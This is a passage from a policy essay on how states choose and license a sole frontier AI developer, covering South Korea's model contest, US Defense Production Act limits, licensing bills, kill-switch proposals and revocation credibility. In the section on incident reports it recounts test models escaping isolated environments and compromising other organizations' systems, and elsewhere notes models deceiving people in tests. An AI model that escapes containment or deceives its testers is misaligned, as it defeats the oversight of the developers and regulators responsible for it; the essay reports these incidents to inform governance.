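South Korea has tried this more openly than any other country. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a contest to build national AI models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models. It chose five teams and planned to narrow them to two in stages, providing chips and data to those that remained. Each round was scored out of 100 points, with 40 for benchmarks (standard tests of a model's ability), 35 for expert reviews and 25 for users' opinions.

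The ministry changed the rules after the first round. It had planned to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. The ministry said Naver, which had been a favorite, had adapted foreign models although the rules required training from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. It then added a place that losing teams could apply for. None of them wanted it at first, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). The place eventually went to a startup, Motif Technologies.

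In August, Motif had the highest score of the four teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used international benchmark. It scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research, but the ministry still eliminated it. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores, which the ministry released with the other teams' consent. The figures below come from the newspaper 세계일보's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락… “평가 기준 공개하라”*, except for the users' row, which is the total minus the other rows.

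| Test (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Users (25) | 19.1 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 14.1 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif was second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, before the users' scores were added. The users were 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing, since a familiar brand might have swayed them. The ministry answered that the contest was about practical use as well as performance, and that the teams had agreed to the criteria.

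The formula mattered as much as the users did. The ministry awarded roughly a quarter of a point for each point on the index, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to about four. If the ministry had instead given the best of the four all 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would have finished with about 79 points and LG with about 78, and LG would have been eliminated. Both formulas are defensible, and both fit the published rule that the index counts for 25 points.

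Motif said it wanted an explanation rather than its place back. It got a quick answer, but from a state agency that helps run the contest. The agency dismissed the objection on September 10 and left its detailed reasons for later, according to 김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*.

### From two winners to one company?

After Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April, officials concluded that Korean teams would never catch up if the contest divided chips among them. They announced a separate frontier project for 2027, which Nam (2026) describes in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won in equity, of which 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. Private investors would have to match the state's investment. The money might go into a single new company involving several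 of the country's top developers. Officials aim to come close to the best Chinese open models and do not expect to equal the American leaders.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told lawmakers on October 23 that he had first considered giving this work to the contest's two winners. But the contest provides each company with about 1,000 chips and the new project will provide at least 10,000, so he decided that the jump would look like favoritism and switched to a new public call, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, objected that a company with 16 trillion won in public and private capital could amount to a monopoly privilege, and asked for the papers behind the decision. Bae said that officials had kept minutes of only some meetings, and that lawmakers could look at the draft budget but not have a copy. Park also suggested,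 without offering proof, that the company might become a source of jobs for the government's friends, as 송 reports in *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문"*. Incomplete records make such a charge hard to answer.

The plan was to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipients as early as February 2027, around the time the contest picks its two winners. Those winners may get priority but would not get a place automatically, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The state-owned Korea Development Bank would review the investment, and the ministry had not yet examined whether to admit foreign investors, according to 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The National Assembly passed the budget on December 2. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil.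 next year* (The Korea Times, 2026), which does not name the frontier project.

Even if all the money goes to one company, South Korea will not have granted an exclusive right. The contest's losers can still train whatever they can afford. NC AI said after its elimination that it would pursue its own strategy, and Motif left with the highest-scoring Korean model in the round. There is some doubt about whether the two programs can coexist. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a Korea University professor, expects companies and public agencies to prefer a successful frontier model to the contest's models. Their choices would make the frontier company the national developer in practice, without any ban on other developers.

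### India, Japan and China

India used access to chips to choose a developer. In April 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission picked Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, from 67 applicants to build a national language model, and gave it subsidized use of 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. Sarvam was the first to receive help on that scale, but by September 2025 the mission was supporting about a dozen developers, and none of them had the right to keep others out. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Press reports have since suggested that the government might take a small stake in the company.

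Japan's plan is closer to a single national company. Press reports in December 2025 described a new firm, led by SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks, that would receive about 1 trillion yen in state support over five years to build a model with around a trillion parameters. The economy ministry would invite applications, but the reports already named the likely recipient. If there is no other serious bidder, the tender will not differ much from a sole-source contract. The plan would still leave competitors such as the telecommunications group NTT free to develop their own models.

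China's list is the oldest. In 2017 its science ministry named four companies as "national open innovation platforms": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The press called them the national team. The ministry added the image-recognition firm SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019. Each company was given a field to lead, but the designation did not bar others from working in it. The list was also a poor guide to who would build China's best general-purpose models. Alibaba became one of the leaders, but so did DeepSeek, which did not exist when the ministry drew up the list. A law allowing only the companies named in 2017 to train frontier models would have excluded DeepSeek.

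### What a US government could compel

All these governments have offered money or chips to companies that wanted them. The US government could also compel companies to a limited extent, mainly under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before other orders, though the government still pays. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject such an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item. An order for access to a model already on sale would therefore be fairly easy to defend. An order to train a new model without the usual safeguards would be harder to defend, because the developer could argue that it does not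 supply such a product. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic but turned to the supply-chain designation instead, so the dispute did not settle whether a developer could refuse such an order.

The president can also direct scarce materials to defense work. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Advanced AI chips might well qualify, and a president could then try to keep them from other developers. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that such measures are especially open to dispute without approval from Congress or the courts.

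The Act has large gaps as a tool for creating a sole developer. It does not cover employment contracts, so the president cannot order researchers to stay, and losing its best people would make a developer much less valuable. It gives the president no general power to forbid AI training and no power to take over a company. The original Act allowed the government to requisition some property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The criminal penalty for willful disobedience is at most a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, though the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

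A president who went beyond the statute would face the precedent set in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's influential opinion treats presidential power as strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Recent rulings have also made vague authorizations less useful. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency law that lets presidents "regulate" imports did not allow tariffs. Courts would probably be similarly skeptical of a claim that an old procurement statute permits a national monopoly on frontier AI. But courts often defer to presidents on national security, and a company with no chips could fail before its case is decided.

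The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, which mostly affects how much a seizure costs rather than whether it can happen. A company forced to give its weights to a designated rival would have a strong claim to compensation, since the Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property in 1984. The claim would be weak if a developer only lost its place in the queue for chips. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer that lost a valuable contract as a result sued for compensation. The Court ruled in 1923 that the customer was owed nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

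It is harder to predict how courts would treat a ban on training. They would consider how much value the ban destroyed, what investors had reasonably expected and what kind of government action it was. Developers could still use their data centers for other work. A president might be able to cut off the other developers' supply of chips for a while without new legislation, but Congress would have to pass a law to allow an openly exclusive license.

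### Avoiding today's leader and the government's favorite

Each route tends to favor companies for reasons other than being the best long-term choice. A hurried sole-source contract favors whoever leads at the time. A tender favors companies that already have security-cleared staff and data centers, and a private decision favors those with friends in government. The Korean contest eliminated its benchmark leader, but the vice minister's reasons for advancing the other three included SK Telecom's large-scale commercial deployments and Upstage's tie-up with the Daum internet portal, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Companies with existing customers find it easier to score well on those criteria.

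The usual remedy is to publish the selection criteria. That helps, but the Korean scores show that a state also needs to publish the scoring formula, and preferably try it on older models before anyone submits a new one. User tests should hide who made each model. It also matters who writes the criteria. The Korean ministry settled them with the participating companies and planned to consult the three remaining ones about the last round. This reduces complaints from participants but gives no say to companies that might have entered later. Kalash wants governments to keep procurement competitive, with open tenders and audit trails. An audit trail would at least have given Bae a record to show the lawmakers who asked how the frontier project came about.

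An independent panel can keep ministers from simply choosing a company they are close to, but it has little influence if its scores barely differ. In Korea, the ten outside experts' scores for the best and worst teams were only 2.4 points apart out of 35. The users' scores were 5 points apart, so they had more influence on the result. Independence is probably more valuable at the appeal stage. A body outside the ministry could have examined Motif's complaint without judging its own work, as the Government Accountability Office does with complaints about American tenders.

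The state could also keep a reserve candidate, a second company ready to take over. In the auction example, if the runner-up had enough work to bring its cost down from $11 to $8, the renewal price would fall to just under $8. Customers would save $3 on every thousand queries, and the arrangement would pay for itself if the total savings exceeded the cost of keeping the second company going. But a reserve that trains its own frontier models is a rival, and the case for a single developer depends on there being no rivals. A weaker version would forbid the reserve to train frontier models but give it cleared staff and a right to the leader's weights if the leader failed. Kalash suggests something similar for companies that receive public support, with a third party holding their safety documentation or essential model infrastructure in escrow. A reserve that did not train frontier models could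 keep a service running, but it might struggle to build the next model.

Fixed terms let officials consider other developers on a known date without having to accuse the current one of anything. The technology moves so fast that the Korean ministry revises its development targets every six months, which is a reason to keep terms short. But a company that may lose its role in two years will hesitate to build a data center that takes longer than that to pay for itself. The state could own the data center and ask companies to bid only for the job of running it, so that a new winner could take over without rebuilding anything. The incumbent would still have more experienced staff going into the next auction.

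## What a license grants, requires and can take away

Once a state has chosen a developer, the license sets out what the company may do, what it must do in return and how it could lose that right. American researchers and lawmakers have proposed licenses for the whole industry since 2023, and their proposals contain most of the clauses an exclusive license would need.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

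In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke those licenses. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that regulators need safety standards, information about what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. They suggested requiring a license to release frontier models, and possibly to develop them, as one means of enforcement. The paper's 24 contributors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, warned against overregulation and conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put into law.

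In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to test models before deployment and report incidents, and would be subject to audits by the body. The senators also wanted conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff and suggested that state attorneys general might share in enforcement.

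None of this became law, and later bills focused on reviewing models. One Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created the office within the Commerce Department. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the largest systems to submit them to an Energy Department program for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

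The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, proposes a much stricter form of licensing. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) to train. The pause would last until a new Department of AI had a full staff and clear rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The charter would work as a license because building without one would be illegal.

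The pause would start automatically, but ending it would depend on officials. A president who disliked the industry could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty. The bill seems unlikely to become law. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described its chances in Congress as slim, and it has remained in committee.

Press accounts of the bill mention no limit on the number of charters, so the bill would not create an exclusive license. But the department could set conditions so demanding that only one company could meet them.

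### The activity and the threshold

A license has to name the activity that would otherwise be illegal. If that activity is selling a model, a developer can train a dangerous one and use it privately without permission. If it is training, officials can step in before a dangerous model exists, but they have to judge a plan instead of a finished model. The Sanders–Casar bill would cover both stages. Under an exclusive license, everyone else must give up each activity the license names. A ban on "developing" advanced AI could then apply to a university that adapts a downloaded model, unless the drafters exempt it.

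Most proposals use the amount of computation in training to decide which models they cover, because officials can estimate it before training starts. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would reach the 2026 bill's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 29 days. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has a threshold of 10²⁶, which would take the same chips about 290 days. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the 2026 bill would cover a model that OpenAI released in March 2023.

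A fixed threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take a tenth of that in a little over two years. In an ordinary licensing system, the model would then escape review. With a single licensee, a rival could also lawfully train a model as good as the one the license had reserved for one company. To keep the license exclusive, the state would have to lower the threshold repeatedly and would eventually forbid work that small laboratories do now.

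The 2025 bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition by rule. This flexibility makes sense when the definition sets the threshold for who must take a test. If there were only one licensee, an official could use the same power to outlaw a competitor just before it caught up.

The alternative is to define the threshold by what a model can do, which is closer to the actual danger but leaves more to argue about. On September 3, when Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first summarized their plan, superintelligence included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By the time they introduced the bill, a system had to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A model that equals people at most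 tasks without surpassing them would therefore fall under the earlier definition but not the later one. (Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.)

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include a system's capacity to deceive humans or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Current models sometimes deceive people in tests, so the bill could ban products already on sale if read strictly, though it might ban nothing if read loosely. A regulator that can choose how to read it has a great deal of power over a developer, especially one that cannot move to another country.

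### Conditions, inspection and reporting

Entry conditions are what a company must show before it gets a license. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a developer would have to submit its plans before starting work and obtain final approval before public release. A license could also require, for example, defenses against foreign spies or a tested way to shut a model down.

A regulator with many applicants can reject the weak ones and still have an industry. If the only licensee fails a condition, rejecting it would leave the state without a frontier developer, so officials will be tempted to waive the condition. The state should therefore settle its conditions before it chooses the company, while it can still choose another.

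Inspection lets the regulator check what the company tells it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at reactor sites, and a state could likewise station its own staff inside a developer. Anderljung and colleagues argue that the assessment of a model's risks should continue after release, since people may discover new abilities in it or new ways to enhance it. An inspection clause should cover models that the company uses only internally, as well as new models and updates to old ones, since an update can also be dangerous.

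Because a sole developer would have no domestic rivals, inspectors could compare its new model only with its older ones, foreign models that anyone can download, and any models the government had trained itself.

Incident reports also lose some of their value when there is only one developer, for the same reason. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had reached other organizations' real systems, and Meta acknowledged one, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts. Similar failures at three companies suggest a problem with how the industry tests its models. If only one company had been testing frontier models, officials could not easily have told whether the problem was general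 or due to that company's carelessness.

A reporting clause should define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and specify who sees the report. A sole developer could argue that publishing its failures would help foreign competitors, and that would sometimes be true. But if only the regulator sees the reports, nobody else can tell whether the regulator is acting on them. One compromise is to also send the full report to a legislative committee and publish a shorter version after a fixed delay.

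### Duration and renewal

A new American nuclear reactor gets a license for up to 40 years, and a television station gets one for eight. Either term would be long for frontier AI, even for a developer with data centers to pay off.

Under American administrative law, a license for a continuing activity generally stays in force past its expiry date if the holder applied for renewal in time and the agency has not yet decided. This protects companies from slow officials, but it also means that an agency can in effect renew a license by never making a difficult decision.

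Renewal can become nearly automatic in other ways. Until 1996, a company that wanted a broadcaster's frequency could apply for it when the license came up for renewal, and the Federal Communications Commission would compare the two. The existing broadcaster nearly always won. Congress then changed the law so that the commission considers other applicants only after it has refused to renew the existing license.

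If there is only one license, applying at renewal may be the only lawful way for another company to enter the market. A rule like the one for broadcasters would block that route unless the regulator was already prepared to remove the existing developer. A state could instead set different durations for the two parts of an exclusive license. The developer's permission to train would continue as long as it met its conditions, while the ban on other companies would lapse after, say, four years unless the legislature voted to extend it. If the ban lapsed, other companies could start to compete with the existing developer, though they might need years to catch up. A state that wanted the developer to be able to pause would lose some of that ability by allowing competition.

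### Who can stop a model

A regulator can suspend a license to stop an activity temporarily, or revoke it to end the right to carry out that activity. The Sanders–Casar bill would provide for both. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, and the company could lose its authorization to operate. The government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, and people who broke the law recklessly could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk describes as a legal action forcing a company to dissolve.

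A narrower House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The companies would also have to build the technical means to do so, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). A license for a sole developer would need a similar clause, because hospitals and power companies might be running the model on their own computers, and an order to suspend it would achieve little if the developer could not reach those copies.

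Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would make it much harder to stop a model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes the draft, relying on a report in Politico. Only a federal court in Washington, D.C., could block a model's release or continued operation, and only the Commerce Department could ask it to. The department would have to show an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Anthropic defended the draft as a sensible version of policies it had advocated since June.

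Sanders and Casar's bill puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to wait if it cannot satisfy the department, while Anthropic's lets the developer go ahead until the government proves its case. This difference matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, which is common with new ones. Evidence that harm is imminent may appear only after release.

With a sole developer, requiring a court order would prevent a president angry at the company from halting its work without persuading a judge. But the president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and if the secretary preferred not to act, no other agency could bring the case. The drafters could keep the court-order requirement and let others bring cases too, perhaps an independent inspector or, as Blumenthal and Hawley suggested in 2023, the state attorneys general.

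A licensee also needs a way to appeal. American agencies generally have to give a licensee written notice and a chance to comply before they suspend or revoke a license, unless the violation was willful or public safety requires faster action. An agency can nearly always make a safety argument about frontier AI, so agencies could easily end up using that exception in most cases. Courts can pause an order while they consider an appeal, but the appeal may take months. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, more than six months passed between the supply-chain designation and the appeals court's ruling.

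If an order to stop a model takes effect at once, a mistaken regulator can shut down the country's only frontier developer for half a year while a court reviews the order, but if the order waits for the court, a dangerous model can keep running for just as long. A license could let the regulator stop a model immediately but have the order expire after two or three weeks unless a judge extended it. That would limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious order and give officials a reason to collect their evidence quickly.

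### Voluntary review

A government may get something close to a license without passing a law. In June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before public release. A company could refuse, but the government buys AI systems, controls exports and has many other ways to put pressure on a company.

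Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses 40 by waiting for officials to finish their tests. If it releases the model early, there is a 25 percent chance that the government will find a way to block it, and the developer would then lose 400. The expected loss from releasing early is 100, so the developer waits. The review works like a license as long as the developer believes that releasing early is riskier than waiting.

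Companies had good reason to believe it, because that same month the government used export controls against Anthropic, suspending two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over national security concerns. OpenAI said in June that it would limit new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests.

In July officials reportedly went further and began deciding who could use the restricted models. Anthropic had been choosing which organizations could use its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program, Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. One of CNBC's sources said that officials would use Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, to approve the companies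 that get new models.

A White House official denied this, saying the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The report about partner lists relies on two unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than the June suspension, which other accounts also describe. Still, after that suspension, a company may ask for approval even if nobody requires it.

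An informal license lacks the clauses that protect the company. The developer has no published conditions to meet and can hardly appeal when officials refuse an approval that does not officially exist. Informality does let officials respond quickly to a model that no legislature anticipated. It also lets them choose a developer without announcing it, by clearing one company's model promptly and taking longer over a competitor's.

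These controls also apply only to companies that a government can pressure. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that the United States would lose the race if it "bogged" itself down in rules that others ignored.

### A license only to pre-train

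A state can also limit a sole developer by licensing it for only part of the work. A reader commenting on Hadshar and Davidson's 2024 note proposed letting one project do pre-training, the first stage of training a model, but not sell services. Other companies would adapt the models and compete for customers, as in Hadshar and Davidson's own sketch of a pre-training project.

The licensee could not use its position at the frontier to take over law, medicine or advertising, because it would have no products in those markets. It would also have less reason to rush to release a model before a competitor. The state could still control the most expensive stage of training at one site.

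However, the end of pre-training is hard to define. Developers now use a great deal of computing power in the later stages, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Suppose pre-training takes 10²⁶ operations and a customer uses a fifth as many, 2 × 10²⁵, to adapt the model. The customer's share alone would exceed the Sanders–Casar threshold. The state would have to license customers too, or accept that unlicensed companies were doing some of the most consequential training.

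Giving customers the model's weights would weaken security, since a thief would have many more places to steal them from. The licensee could keep the weights and let customers adapt the model on its own computers, but it would then see what each customer was building. Even under a ban on sales, a developer could still use its best model to speed up its own research or give private advice to officials, so the license would need to restrict those activities separately.

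### AT&T's 1956 decree

The United States once imposed similar limits on a telephone monopoly. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, to separate it from Western Electric, its equipment-making subsidiary. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. It also had to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents to American companies for free, and future ones at reasonable rates.

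The limit on AT&T's business had unplanned effects. Researchers at its Bell Labs created the Unix operating system around 1970. Because the company could not go into the software business, it supplied the source code to universities for a small fee. Unix became a foundation of modern computing, largely through the work of people outside the company.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how often later patents cited Bell's inventions with how often they cited other companies' patents from the same year and field. After Bell's patents became free to license in 1956, citations to them rose relative to the comparison group, as other companies built more on Bell's inventions. An earlier version of the study put the increase at about 17 percent over the first five years, mostly from young and small companies.

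Watzinger and colleagues found that the increase came entirely from outside telecommunications, and they attribute the lack of effect within the industry to AT&T's control of the market. A new company could use Bell's patents to make a better telephone switch, but AT&T bought its switches from Western Electric, so there was hardly anyone to sell it to. Citations are only a rough measure of innovation, and this was a single case. But the contrast between industries is hard to explain if the free patents were useless or if American innovation was speeding up everywhere.

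A pre-training license could work the same way. If it gave other companies access to the developer's models on fair terms, they might create useful products in fields the developer could not enter. They would probably not produce a better frontier model, because an exclusive license would forbid them to train one. A state that wanted competition at the frontier would have to end the exclusivity as well.

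Licensing a patent gives others the right to use an invention whose design is already public, but releasing model weights hands over the working system, and the state cannot take it back if someone uses it to plan an attack. The decree's different treatment of old and new patents may be more useful for AI. The state could require a sole developer to share its older models cheaply once experts had studied their dangers, while letting it charge more for the latest one so that it still had a reason to improve.

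### When revoking the license costs too much

The Defense Department opposed separating AT&T from Western Electric because it relied on both for military work. The Justice Department gave up the separation it had sued for, though it is hard to know how much the Defense Department's opposition influenced the settlement. A state that depended on one AI developer would have the same reason not to revoke that developer's license.

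Suppose inspectors find a 2 percent risk that the only licensed developer will cause 1,000 units of harm (the numbers here are invented). The expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. Revoking the license would remove that risk but cause 50 units of harm, because hospitals, agencies and businesses would lose a service they rely on. The state therefore tolerates the risk. The developer can do the same arithmetic, so it has little reason to fear a threat to revoke.

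If a reserve supplier could take over 80 percent of the service, the state would lose only 10 by revoking the license. That is less than the expected harm of 20, so the threat to revoke becomes credible. More generally, if *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *L* the loss from a complete shutdown and *s* the share of the service that a reserve can cover, the state gains from revoking when *pH* is greater than (1 − *s*)*L*. With *H* at 1,000 and *L* at 50, the results are as follows.

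| Share of the service that a reserve can cover | Loss from revoking | Risk above which the state gains from revoking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% |
| 40% | 30 | 3% |
| 60% | 20 | 2% |
| 80% | 10 | 1% |

The reserve can be worthwhile even if the state never uses it. In this example, a reckless developer without a reserve in place could safely run a risk of just under 5 percent, for an expected harm of almost 50. With an 80 percent reserve, it would have to keep the risk under 1 percent and the expected harm under 10. The state should therefore be willing to pay up to about 40 for the reserve. The reserve would be worth less if the developer were already careful.

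The developer can also undo the effect by making itself harder to replace. If it persuades more agencies to build their work around its model and the loss from a shutdown rises to 200, an 80 percent reserve still leaves a loss of 40. The state would need to cover more than 90 percent of the service to make the original threat credible again. A license could slow this by requiring public agencies to keep their data in formats that other models can use and to practice switching suppliers.

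A reserve might also fail for the same reason as the developer. A reserve that runs a copy of the developer's model can take over when the company has lied to inspectors or mistreated customers, but not when the model itself is dangerous, because the copy has the same flaw. In that case, the reserve needs an older model that inspectors trust or one that somebody else trained, and either would probably cover less of the service.

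Smaller penalties can be credible when revocation is not. Suppose the state would lose 5 by halting all new training, but the halt would cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. The state would avoid an expected harm of 10, so it would gain from ordering the halt even with no reserve. Fines, limits on particular uses and an early end to exclusivity may also harm the public much less than a shutdown. A sole developer has more reason to fear these penalties than revocation, because revocation would deprive the state of its only supplier.

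All of this depends on an estimate of risk that the state and the developer will dispute. The state will know fairly well what a shutdown would cost, because every affected agency will tell it. The risk of a catastrophe is much more uncertain, and the developer will have most of the relevant evidence. If the developer convinces officials that the risk is 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, the expected harm falls from 20 to 2, and even a state with an 80 percent reserve will leave the license in place.

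## Board appointments and vetoes held by the state

When revoking its only developer's license would do too much harm, a state can still influence the company's decisions through board appointments and vetoes. A director appointed by the state can read a new model's test results before release and vote on whether to release it. A veto lets officials block a single decision without stopping the rest of the business.

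### Five powers over a company's leadership

| Power | What the state gains | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | Votes, and access to the board's papers | Win a vote alone, unless its appointees are a majority |
| Approving executives | A way to keep out unsuitable people | Pick the candidates or direct them afterward |
| Removing directors or executives | Influence over everything they do, since they could lose their jobs | Choose their successors, unless it also appoints |
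| Sending observers | Early information | Vote or stop anything |
| Vetoing listed decisions | A block on particular acts, such as a merger | Make the company act, or stop something that isn't on the list |

The US Defense Department already approves directors at some private companies. When a foreign company owns an American contractor that does classified work, the department can require outside directors who are American citizens with security clearances, and it must approve each one. A sole AI developer with shareholders from many countries, as in Bostrom's plan, would probably need a similar arrangement.

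Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, whoever appointed them. If a director appointed by the energy secretary learns that a new model has failed a safety test, she can argue and vote for a delay, but she cannot simply follow the secretary's orders. She may also breach her duty of confidentiality if she tells the secretary about the test without the company's agreement. A board observer usually owes no such duties, so a contract can more easily let him report what he hears.

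A company's founding documents can broaden these duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Directors of such corporations must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A state could write a safety mandate into that purpose, and every director would then have to consider it. Enforcement would still be weak, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

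### COMSAT's three presidential directors

State-appointed directors are not unusual. US presidents used to name five of the eighteen directors at each of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the British government chooses the BBC's chair. Senator Sanders has proposed public board seats at AI companies. The closest precedent for a single American company developing a new technology is probably the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT).

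According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Kennedy administration wanted a global satellite system in 1961 to win influence in developing countries. Officials expected AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only developed countries. The Defense Department preferred private ownership, which it thought would be quicker. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments, and the Justice Department wanted public ownership because of the monopoly risk. The departments compromised on a private company with some state influence.

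The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created COMSAT, which sought profit, had a public mission and was expressly not a government agency. Telephone and telegraph carriers got half the shares and the general public got the other half. The president named three of the fifteen directors, the carriers elected six, and the public shareholders elected six. Several senators considered the plan a giveaway to AT&T and filibustered it until the Senate voted to cut off a filibuster for the first time since 1927. COMSAT's share sale raised $200 million, and investors wanted more shares than it had to sell.

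In 1964 the United States and its allies formed Intelsat, an international organization that owned the satellite system, and COMSAT managed the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by 1969. Countries voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes at first and never less than 50.5 percent under the initial agreements.

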